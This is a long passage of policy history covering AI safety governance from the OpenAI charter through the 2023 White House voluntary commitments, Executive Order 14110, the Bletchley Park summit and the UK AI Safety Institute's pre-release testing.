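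### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Musk, Sam Altman and other donors pledging $1 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, had been in Puerto Rico as a Google researcher. In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter, which had no outside signatories. OpenAI said the charter reflected two years of work on its strategy and comments from people inside and outside the organization.

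The charter says that OpenAI's main duty is to humanity and that it expects to publish less of its research as safety concerns grow. It also says that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

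No other early principle committed a company to giving up something so valuable. But outsiders probably couldn't prove that OpenAI had broken the promise, because OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival shared its values, whether it was careful enough and how close it was. Under the charter, the details would be worked out in case-by-case agreements.

The charter had some force inside the company. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it said investors and employees had to sign agreements putting the charter ahead of their financial returns. The agreements gave management a defence against investors who wanted more profit, but they did not give the public, or an employee who thought the company was racing, a way to enforce the clause.

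### Two accounts of the community's growth

Ahmed and colleagues start their history of the AI safety community in the early 2000s and say it formed when several overlapping groups merged. Some people came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Others came from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, or from the study of human extinction.

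As they describe it, newcomers learn the arguments on web forums and get career advice, forecasters estimate dates and probabilities for advanced AI, and researchers turn the worry into technical problems. Prize competitions then attract outsiders. In September 2022, for example, the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its own estimates of the danger from AI.

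Ahmed and colleagues use an imaginary student to show how this leads to influence. She joins a university reading group, moves on to the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings on safety papers. Eventually she notices that the community that influenced her career choices is also shaping how companies, journalists and policymakers think. Ahmed and colleagues expect the community to continue to be heard in public debate because people like her work in so many companies, universities and policy organisations. An official could then hear the same view from an engineer, a professor and a think tank and assume that they had reached it independently.

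They also credit part of the community's move into the mainstream in 2022 to funding from the Future Fund. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt that November, but the community continued.

People inside the community gave a different account. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed the interest of 2015 to rapid progress in speech recognition, image recognition and self-driving cars, which suddenly made distant effects on society look pressing. Belfield, who worked at the same Cambridge centre, accepts that the community had access to top decision-makers, but thinks it also benefited from having an unfamiliar, technical subject and fairly united aims, and from arriving before politicians had taken sides. By his account, its campaigning in 2015 shaped the debate and later contributed to national strategies.

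The insiders tend to assess their own work. The Future of Life Institute calls the Asilomar principles one of the most influential sets of their kind. When Open Philanthropy (2017) reviewed the first grant round, the institute's staff read the review before publication. Independent checking seems rare in the research as well. A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. None cited an outside replication or audit of its central claim, though this evidence is tentative because one person did all the coding.

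The two accounts mostly fit together. Progress in AI explains why many people became interested around 2015, but everyone could see that progress, including people with different worries. Donors help explain why this group could hire staff, hold conferences and have a research agenda ready. Yet Tallinn and Musk were backing or advising these organisations before the first conference, so conviction came before at least some of the money. Ahmed and colleagues describe a community and show how it could have had influence, but they do not trace any government decision to it or show that a given policy would have been different without it.

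### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Ahmed and colleagues set aside the "AI ethics" researchers and activists, who study documented harms such as biased facial recognition. The press and members of both groups often present AI ethics and AI safety as opponents. Safety researchers tend to think catastrophe deserves attention because it would be irreversible. Many ethics researchers answer that talk of future superintelligence flatters AI companies and draws attention away from people already hurt by existing systems.

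The two groups were not clearly separate at first. The Puerto Rico conference had whole sessions on jobs and law, and at Asilomar Yoshua Bengio said that making AI benefit everyone was central to safety, because an unequal society would be more likely to misuse it. Belfield lists both OpenAI and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, among the AI community's achievements. But the two groups increasingly had their own conferences and funders.

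Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 made the division much more bitter. Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell and had shown that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, she wrote a paper on the drawbacks of ever-larger language models, including energy use and the prejudices they absorb from training text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. The company said the paper had ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but she says Google fired her. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest, but Google did not take her back, and it dismissed Mitchell two months later.

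The protest was about as large as the one over Maven and also concerned a subject on which Google had published principles, but this time the employees did not get what they wanted. Perhaps the managers thought a contract was easier to give up than control over what their researchers publish. Ethics researchers learned that a company could remove internal critics when their findings concerned its main product. Gebru set up an independent institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations. By comparison, the Future Fund had committed about $130 million by mid-2022, though only part of that went to AI.

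The split's effect on whom governments consulted is less clear. Before 2023 the ethics side often had more influence. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act concentrated on uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a specialist in algorithmic fairness, helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Officials who wanted advice on catastrophe went to the safety community, which later found the British government especially receptive. Because the two groups had little contact, an official could consult one thoroughly and hardly hear from the other, so the way officials framed a question strongly influenced who answered it. Gebru's dismissal probably made this worse by removing an ethics researcher from a company that governments would later consult, but no available record shows an official choosing one adviser over another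 because of it.

### Governments before 2023

Governments agreed their first shared AI principles through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Its secretariat convened more than 50 experts from governments, business, universities, unions and civil society in 2018, and 42 countries adopted the result, which was not legally binding, in May 2019. Its five principles for AI systems cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability, and it also makes five recommendations to governments. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed non-binding principles based on the OECD's.

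The OECD's text leaves out superintelligence, self-improving systems and races between developers, all of which the Asilomar principles covered. This suggests that the researchers' campaign did not strongly shape it. The OECD did ask for AI systems to be robust and safe throughout their lives, but engineers and regulators ask the same of lifts and aircraft, so the request is weak evidence of the researchers' influence. The researchers may have helped to put AI on the agenda, but on this evidence they did not get governments to adopt their most distinctive fears.

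The European Union's group of 52 experts published its ethics guidelines in April 2019. Belfield counts the group among the AI community's successes. But one of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that industry dominated it, that it had only four ethicists, and that other members had softened the "red lines" he had helped to draft against uses such as autonomous weapons.

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of either AI or biotechnology. The interviewees included civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people in companies and non-profits. The interviews took place from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted between 30 and 80 minutes each. They covered the dangers of the next 50 to 100 years, existing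 safeguards and what stood in the way of better ones. Nathan and Hyams then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into four themes.

Interviewees were sceptical, thinking existing arrangements inadequate and expecting governments to act only after a disaster. One interviewee who had written AI policy was unsure how anyone would respond to a large international crisis involving AI. In comments grouped under "realism", interviewees described how states compete and how budgets favour immediate problems. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", too busy to think beyond the next thing.

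They were more hopeful about influence, and believed that a well-placed person could change policy by finding the right words early, before political positions had hardened. One interviewee helped a congressional staffer make a small change to the wording of a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research. He said the member of Congress neither understood the issue nor cared about it. This is close to what Haas would predict for a politician with no settled view. It also shows that we may learn little about a person's convictions from a change in wording they approved.

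The last theme, "governance outside of government", covered codes of conduct, research incentives and private funders. Several interviewees found these more promising than anything states might do. Hardly anyone mentioned new public bodies, such as a commissioner for future generations.

Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people and do not claim that they represent all policymakers. They began with trusted contacts and asked for introductions, which got them access to senior people but may have favoured those already interested in catastrophic risk. The pandemic broke out partway through, and some of the bleakest remarks are about disease. Even for these interviewees, the subject was awkward to raise. One warned that "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that in three to five years he could tell a four-star general that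 he worked on existential risk without the general taking him for "a doomsday prepper".

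## 2023: Open letters and the White House voluntary commitments

Some of the people Nathan and Hyams interviewed had struggled to mention catastrophe to senior leaders, but three years later the heads of AI companies were raising it themselves. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022, and its success set off a race among the large technology companies. Less than eight months later, on 21 July 2023, seven companies announced their safety commitments at the White House. So much happened between those dates that it is easy to credit the wrong event for the commitments.

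### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for watermarking of AI-generated material, independent audits, legal liability for harm, and official tracking of very large computing facilities.

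The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatories to the pause letter. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and everyone else first heard of it when asked to sign. The Decoder names Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and three DeepMind researchers among the signatories. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did not. After the letter leaked early, pranksters added false names, and the institute had to tighten its checks.

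Critics attacked the letter from opposite sides. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper Google had tried to suppress, replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and flooding the internet with synthetic text. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. Others asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and whether a pause would let other countries catch up.

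The institute answered that it also cared about present harms and had supported the EU's AI Act. It said that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that the amount of computation used in training could serve as a measure of power. It also believed that the laboratories would privately welcome a pause but felt unable to stop alone. If so, the letter gave them an opportunity to stop together, but no leading laboratory took it. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, later made the more modest and more plausible claim that the letter had started a global debate.

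### Hinton, the Senate and the one-sentence statement

On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise the company while he worked there. Unlike the engineers who resigned over Maven, he made no demands of Google, which he said had behaved responsibly. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise earlier protests at Google, complained that he had not stood up for Gebru when it would have mattered.

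Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He proposed a government agency that would license the most capable models, and said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Keegan (2023) wrote in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* that some executives had practically begged for regulation. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI could afford a licence more easily than a start-up.

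Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Critics replied that executives who believed this could stop building the systems, and that the warning made their products sound powerful. The three executives had not signed the March letter, whose proposed pause would have interrupted their work, but the May statement required nothing of them because it proposed no specific action.

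### How the White House obtained the commitments

The White House had started work on AI before most of this happened. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, writes that Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show Joe Biden what AI could do. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, say that Biden was shown ChatGPT in April and that he also saw fake videos of himself. If Levy has the month right, Biden may have seen the demonstration before the pause letter appeared.

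In April the White House's chief cyber adviser, Anne Neuberger, met executives from companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. She urged them to consider watermarking, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Watermarking is one of the few July commitments that a public source traces to an earlier request by a particular official.

On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The officials included the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, his deputy, Bruce Reed, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Biden dropped in. The White House (2023) listed three main subjects: openness about AI systems, ways to check that they are safe, and protection from attackers. All three reappear in the July commitments. Officials had probably planned the meeting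 before the news about Hinton, which came only three days earlier.

Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI that June, gave the fullest official account on a Washington AI Network (2024) podcast. He said Biden and Harris invited the chief executives in May to discuss the need for voluntary commitments, officials then worked on these with the companies, which "came back in July" with the result. But the White House's summary of the May meeting mentions no such plan, only that the executives would stay in touch. Officials may have raised it privately, or Buchanan, speaking a year later, may have remembered the meeting as having a clearer purpose than it did.

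No drafts are public, so outsiders cannot tell who wrote which clause. Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection were not at the May meeting but signed in July, and the record does not show when they joined or whether they could change anything. Aides also credit Barack Obama with helping to prepare the companies to accept testing before release, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*, which cites NBC News. These aides worked for Obama and Biden and had reason to flatter them.

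Buchanan came from the network of experts and donors that had grown up since 2015. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a White House official, hired him from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave that centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and his senior staff. The documents show that when ChatGPT appeared, the White House already employed someone who had studied AI and security for years, which is how Haas expects experts to gain lasting influence. They concern his hiring, well before the July talks, and do not show that he did Anthropic any favours.

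### What the seven companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The first is about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out what harm it could do.

| Promise | How much it demanded |
|---|---|
| Red-team models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and bias | Companies already did some of this, and no test result would oblige them to hold back a model |
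| Share safety information with other companies and governments | They had only to "work toward" this, and could set up the forum themselves |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work | Fairly specific about access and insider threats, but the weights were also their most valuable trade secret |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Adding AI to an existing reward scheme was enough |
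| Mark AI-generated sound and images | No deadline, and no mention of text |
| Publish reports on new models' abilities and limits | A clear duty for significant releases, though companies could withhold dangerous findings |
| Prioritise research on bias, privacy and other risks to society | No amount or measure |
| Develop AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change | Close to ordinary business |

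The law firm Slaughter and May noted soon after that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the commitments did not specify who would do the testing or what it would involve. A White House official told reporters that some of the promises would change what companies did, but did not say which ones. The promise to issue reports was probably one of them, since it covered every significant new model within scope, whereas companies had previously chosen what to disclose.

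Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* found larger gaps. The companies did not agree on when it was safe to publish a model's weights for public download, as Meta had done with some of its models. They also did not say how test results would affect release decisions. A company could find that its model helped people make weapons, report only part of this, release the model anyway and still claim to have kept the first promise.

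Biden made the commitments sound stricter than they were. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that companies would assess their systems' risks and publish the results. The detailed text required them to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that this was responsible. The exception is sensible, since a full report could include instructions for making a pathogen, but it let each company decide what was responsible to publish. Many of the promises also applied only to models beyond the existing frontier, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could avoid them.

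Enforcement was weaker still. According to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), Zients told NPR that the government would use "every lever" it had, but that legislation was also necessary. Buchanan thought that because the companies had made their promises to the public, anyone could read their reports and hold them to account. This is only partly true if accountability is defined as it is in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which requires that outsiders can see what a company does and that a competent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. The commitments gave the public some of the information it needed but did not provide such a body.

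### Why July, and why these promises

The letters are a poor explanation for the timing of the commitments. The Center for AI Safety's statement came out 26 days after the chief executives' meeting, so it cannot have started the process. The pause letter came out before the meeting and may have made officials more willing to act, but no participant has publicly described it as decisive. The commitments also leave out the letter's main demand, a pause, along with audits and liability. Both the letter and the commitments include watermarking, but Neuberger could have got the idea from many other places.

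Safety researchers do seem to have influenced the content by another route. Hardly anyone outside their community worried in 2023 that a model might copy itself, yet the companies promised to test for it. OpenAI had already let an outside group of safety researchers look for this ability in GPT-4, so the idea could have reached the White House through the companies rather than through any letter. Buchanan credited civil society with the promise to publish reports. Such reports go back to "model cards", which Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed while they worked at Google. Google signed this commitment two years after pushing both women out.

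Public alarm is often hard to distinguish from the alarm of people in power. Levy says all of this happened because ChatGPT had stunned the world, and surveys showed that most Americans wanted regulation. But officials mostly described Biden's own reaction. Reed said in an interview carried by Fortune (2023) that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" and mentioned the images of Biden's dog. He added that *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, gave Biden more to worry about. The film reached American cinemas only nine days before the announcement, so it can have had little influence on the commitments. Biden's regret that the government had been slow to deal with social media is better evidence of his motives, because he repeated it when he announced the commitments. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023)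 adds that some key officials thought the companies had been reckless in releasing their first products. ChatGPT therefore explains the timing well, though mainly through its effect on a small number of officials.

The companies' interests explain the limits of what they promised. In *Biden announces AI safeguards after meeting with tech leaders*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) listed what the pledge left out: jobs, competition, the resources needed to build models, and the copyright of writers and artists whose work companies used for training. Promises on any of these could have cost the companies a lot of money. When an interviewer asked Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, which commitments had been hardest to get, she did not name one, but said that operating in a market was "by definition, a constraint" on how far companies could go (Fortune, *White House science adviser says new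 safeguards against A.I. risks*, 2023).

But the companies already had an interest in looking responsible before 2023, and they made no joint pledge to the White House until officials pressed them. They also did not get everything they wanted. The commitments contain no licensing scheme, though Altman had asked for licences and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed them again on the day of the announcement.

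The commitments were voluntary partly because the administration had no new law to use. Congress had only begun to discuss AI, and the promises were, according to their text, meant to last until regulations covered much the same ground. But the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that the administration used in October to demand safety information from developers, was already available in July. Preparing an order took longer than collecting promises, and the companies' agreement in July probably made compulsory reporting easier to introduce. The lack of new legislation does not explain why officials asked for so little in the commitments.

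### Public deliberation and speed

Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected that "a closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" was not enough. She wanted a much wider public debate to bring up issues that companies would never volunteer to address because of the threat to their business models. The omissions from the commitments support her argument. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, accepted that corporate leaders should take part but thought people with no profit motive should lead. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, worried that established firms could shape the rules to suit themselves while newcomers had no say.

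Biden also met civil society advocates in a San Francisco hotel in June and told them to take as long as they needed, and Harris met civil rights and labour leaders. There is no sign that any of them negotiated the text. They could raise concerns with officials, but the companies could refuse to sign, and a pledge without the leading companies would have been worthless. The companies therefore had something close to a veto over each clause.

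Defenders replied that there was no faster way to get anything. Zients recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." The announcement came eleven weeks after the chief executives' meeting, while the European Union was still working on its AI Act after more than two years. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, accepted that it was easy to call the commitments "too weak, too vague, and too late", especially next to the European law, but defended them given America's legislative situation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was less enthusiastic. Common Dreams quotes him as seeing good things in the process but finding the content "a bit of a mixed bag". He also thought voluntary efforts helped show that safeguards would not end innovation.

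The need for speed is a good reason to negotiate with companies first, but a weaker reason to keep the draft from everyone else. Officials could have published it in June and given people two weeks to comment, which would at least have forced someone to explain why copyright and jobs were missing. The companies would still have had a veto, which only a binding rule could have removed. Kak and Zients agreed on this point.

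### The Frontier Model Forum and Executive Order 14110

Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body meant to develop common safety tests and share good practice. These were the four companies whose chief executives had attended the May meeting. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not founding members. The second commitment required signatories to "establish or join a forum", and the launch came so soon afterwards that at least this promise probably described a plan already under way. Ee and O'Brien suggested that White House support might ease fears that competition law would prevent rival companies from cooperating on safety. But the forum belonged to its members, and the government gained no power over it.

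Raimondo and Zients collected the second group of signatures in September, from companies including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which officials described as building on the commitments. It required developers to report their most powerful models to the government and share safety test results. This applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. No model known at the time had reached the higher figure, so the order, like the pledge, was mostly about future systems. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

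The pause letter resembles this order more than it resembles the July commitments. In March the institute had asked for official tracking of capable models and large pools of computing power, and had suggested measuring a model's power by computation. Other researchers, some of them at the companies, were making similar proposals by the summer, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of the letter's influence. It does suggest that the letter's policy proposals fared better than its main demand, a pause.

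The order also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write testing standards and the Commerce Department to issue guidance on watermarks. Officials had 90 days to a year to complete most tasks, and the safety tasks were due first. Buchanan stressed that the order did not limit what companies could build. It required them to give the government much more detail than they had promised to publish, but he said officials had no legal authority to make them publish it.

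Campaigners may have had more success with other parts of the order, which dealt with civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and workers. Labour and civil rights groups had put significant pressure on the White House to address harms that people were already suffering, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune. The American Civil Liberties Union was among the groups that met officials. Workers' rights were almost absent from the July promises but had their own section in the October order. The pressure may have worked, or the subject may have been easier to include once the president was instructing his own departments and no longer needed seven companies to agree.

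## 2023: The Bletchley Park summit and the first AI safety institutes

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It began two days after Biden signed his executive order. The United States and China both signed a declaration there about the dangers of the most capable models, and the British and American governments each set up an institute to test them. As recently as that March, the British government had put growth first in a white paper on AI and called it premature to regulate the models behind chatbots.

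### How Britain came to hold a summit

In April 2018, five years before the Bletchley summit, a House of Lords committee proposed that Britain convene a global summit in London, by the end of 2019, on the ethical use of AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, treats this proposal as the forerunner of Bletchley. The proposal anticipated the summit's format but not its subject. The committee worried about biased algorithms, privacy and the market power of a few companies, and it thought AI's real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. The paper cites no document showing that anyone working for Rishi Sunak, who became prime minister in October 2022, took the idea from the Lords.

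On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in Downing Street. A joint statement issued the same day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed, along with disinformation and national security. It describes Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion but does not mention a summit.

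Accounts differ on who raised the idea of a summit. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 Politico article, write that the executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two people with knowledge of the meeting say that Sunak surprised the executives by turning from the economy to the risks of AI, and that he invited them to a summit Britain was already planning for November.

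TIME's sources also recalled Sunak asking why the executives had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That can only be the Center for AI Safety's statement, which came out six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, since the organisers had to collect signatures before publishing. Or the sources may have confused two separate events, in which case they could have made the same mistake about the summit.

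| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A Lords committee proposes a London summit, 2018 | The committee's published report |
| Sunak and the executives discuss existential threats, 24 May 2023 | The joint statement |
| The executives urge Britain to lead a summit | Politico, as cited by Ritchie and colleagues |
| Sunak invites them to a summit already in planning | Two unnamed people, in TIME |
| The companies promise early access to their models | Sunak's speech of 12 June; unnamed people for the claim that he obtained it in May |
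| Ian Hogarth takes over the taskforce, June 2023 | A government announcement |

Politico's version flatters the executives by making them look influential, while TIME's makes Sunak look far-sighted. Both could be right if officials already had a summit in mind when the executives encouraged it. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. Two weeks is a short time to come up with a summit and sound out the Americans, so some planning before 24 May seems likely. A dated planning paper would settle whether officials had started by then.

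### The taskforce and the word "frontier"

The government had set up a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April, modelling it on the unit that ran Britain's COVID-19 vaccine effort. Foundation models are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many uses. The taskforce was meant to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in them and spread their use, as well as make them safe.

The taskforce's emphasis changed in June, when Sunak appointed Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to run it. Hogarth had signed the pause letter, according to Ritchie and colleagues, and that spring he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for the race to "God-like AI" to slow down. By September the body had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, the safety researcher Paul Christiano and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Center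 for AI Safety was one of its partners.

"Frontier AI" was a new label. In a paper that July, Markus Anderljung and others proposed regulating frontier models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Such models needed enormous computing power, so a government could focus on a few of them without regulating most AI companies. Critics replied that this would concentrate power in a few companies and direct attention to speculative dangers. The British government adopted the term anyway. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* describes how it limited the summit's scope to foundation models at the research frontier.

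Jade Leung, Jess Whittlestone and Anderljung all co-wrote the paper. Leung became chief technology officer of the British safety institute, Whittlestone was a delegate at Bletchley, and Anderljung also co-wrote the history that describes how useful the term proved. This overlap fits Haas's theory, but it is also a reason to read that history with some care.

### Experts or an ambitious prime minister

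One account is that a network of experts backed by philanthropic money changed the British government's agenda. Politico published a version of this account in September 2023 under the headline "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". The rival account is that Sunak wanted an international role for Britain and for himself, and adopted ideas that were already in circulation.

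The timing fits the view that experts influenced the decision to hold the summit fairly well. In March ministers were asking how to avoid stifling innovation. By June Sunak was telling a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of extreme risks, and in between he had met three of those pioneers. But they were also chief executives with products to sell, so the meeting is equally good evidence of industry influence. Hogarth was appointed after Sunak had announced the summit. Hogarth and his advisers may have shaped much of what the summit became, but they could not have influenced the decision to hold it from inside government.

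Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of AI safety regulation. The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* quotes a Times editor who thought Sunak had three aims for the summit, only one of which had much to do with AI. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, called it "a big play by the prime minister", though one that voters were unlikely to notice.

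Sunak's reluctance to regulate is more revealing. Anderljung and his co-authors wanted governments to regulate frontier developers. In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak agreed that the companies should not be "marking their own homework", but then said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He accepted the experts' description of the problem and their suggestion that government should test models, but not their call for regulation, which would have upset the companies. Spending £100 million was still more than a publicity gesture.

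Sunak's ambition is the better explanation for why Britain held a summit in 2023, but it doesn't explain the summit's subject. A prime minister seeking prominence could have hosted the Lords' summit on ethics and bias. The experts are the most likely reason he chose catastrophic misuse and loss of control instead. Those ideas were available to him partly because donors had spent years paying people to work on them.

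The first account is weakest on funding, because no public record connects a grant to any decision about the summit. Open Philanthropy faced similar accusations in the United States in 2025, and its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

### What the declaration committed governments to

The UK government (2023) counted 28 countries and the European Union as signatories. Other reports give 27 or 29, probably depending on whether they count the host and the EU.

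In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm through deliberate misuse or problems in controlling them. They were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said that developers of powerful systems had a strong responsibility for making them safe. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies, which they accepted might differ, support research and meet again.

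A government would find it hard to break the declaration's commitments, since the declaration set no limit on what a company could build and created no body to check on anyone. Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" for warning of dangers to national security and then proposing no binding rules. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and is among the more pessimistic people in the field, was more generous. He said that such meetings laid the groundwork for policy, though they did not make it, according to *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023).

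The declaration is remembered mainly because China signed it. Some Conservative politicians, including the former party leader Iain Duncan Smith, opposed inviting China. *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023) reported that the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation in September, during a scandal over alleged spying in Parliament. Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean far less without China, but did not know whether China would come. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) also supported the invitation, on the grounds that Britain could not lead on AI regulation without China.

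China had already endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019, but those did not deal with catastrophe, as the Bletchley Declaration did. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, China was a critical member, one of the few states whose companies might build the models the declaration was concerned with. Signing committed China to little, though, and it did not sign the declaration at the next summit, in Seoul six months later.

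### Testing before release

Fewer parties joined the summit's second agreement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, but not China. The parties agreed that governments had a role in making sure that outsiders tested frontier models. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies, though no government gained the power to stop a release.

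Sunak had already announced on 12 June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, and according to Perrigo he did not explain how the November agreement differed. He also did not say whether governments would get the models' weights or only be able to query the models.

TIME reports that after Rishi Sunak's June speech, a small Downing Street team had to work out what "access" to the companies' models meant. They asked the companies for the model weights. The companies refused, because other governments would then ask for them too and each copy could be stolen. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request and admitted in private that it had been a mistake.

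Snooping was still a problem, because if officials tested a model on the company's own computers, the company could watch and might adjust the model to pass. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type in classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that testers could instead ask for help with a harmless virus, because a model that gives expert advice on one could do the same for a dangerous one.

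The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the summit. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It often did not publish the results, and it usually did not reveal whether a company had acted on them. Irving acknowledged that the tests could find dangers but could not show that a model was safe, and that in a voluntary system the institute had to stay on good terms with the companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the institute for moving "as quickly as a tech startup", but it could test Anthropic's models only with the company's permission.

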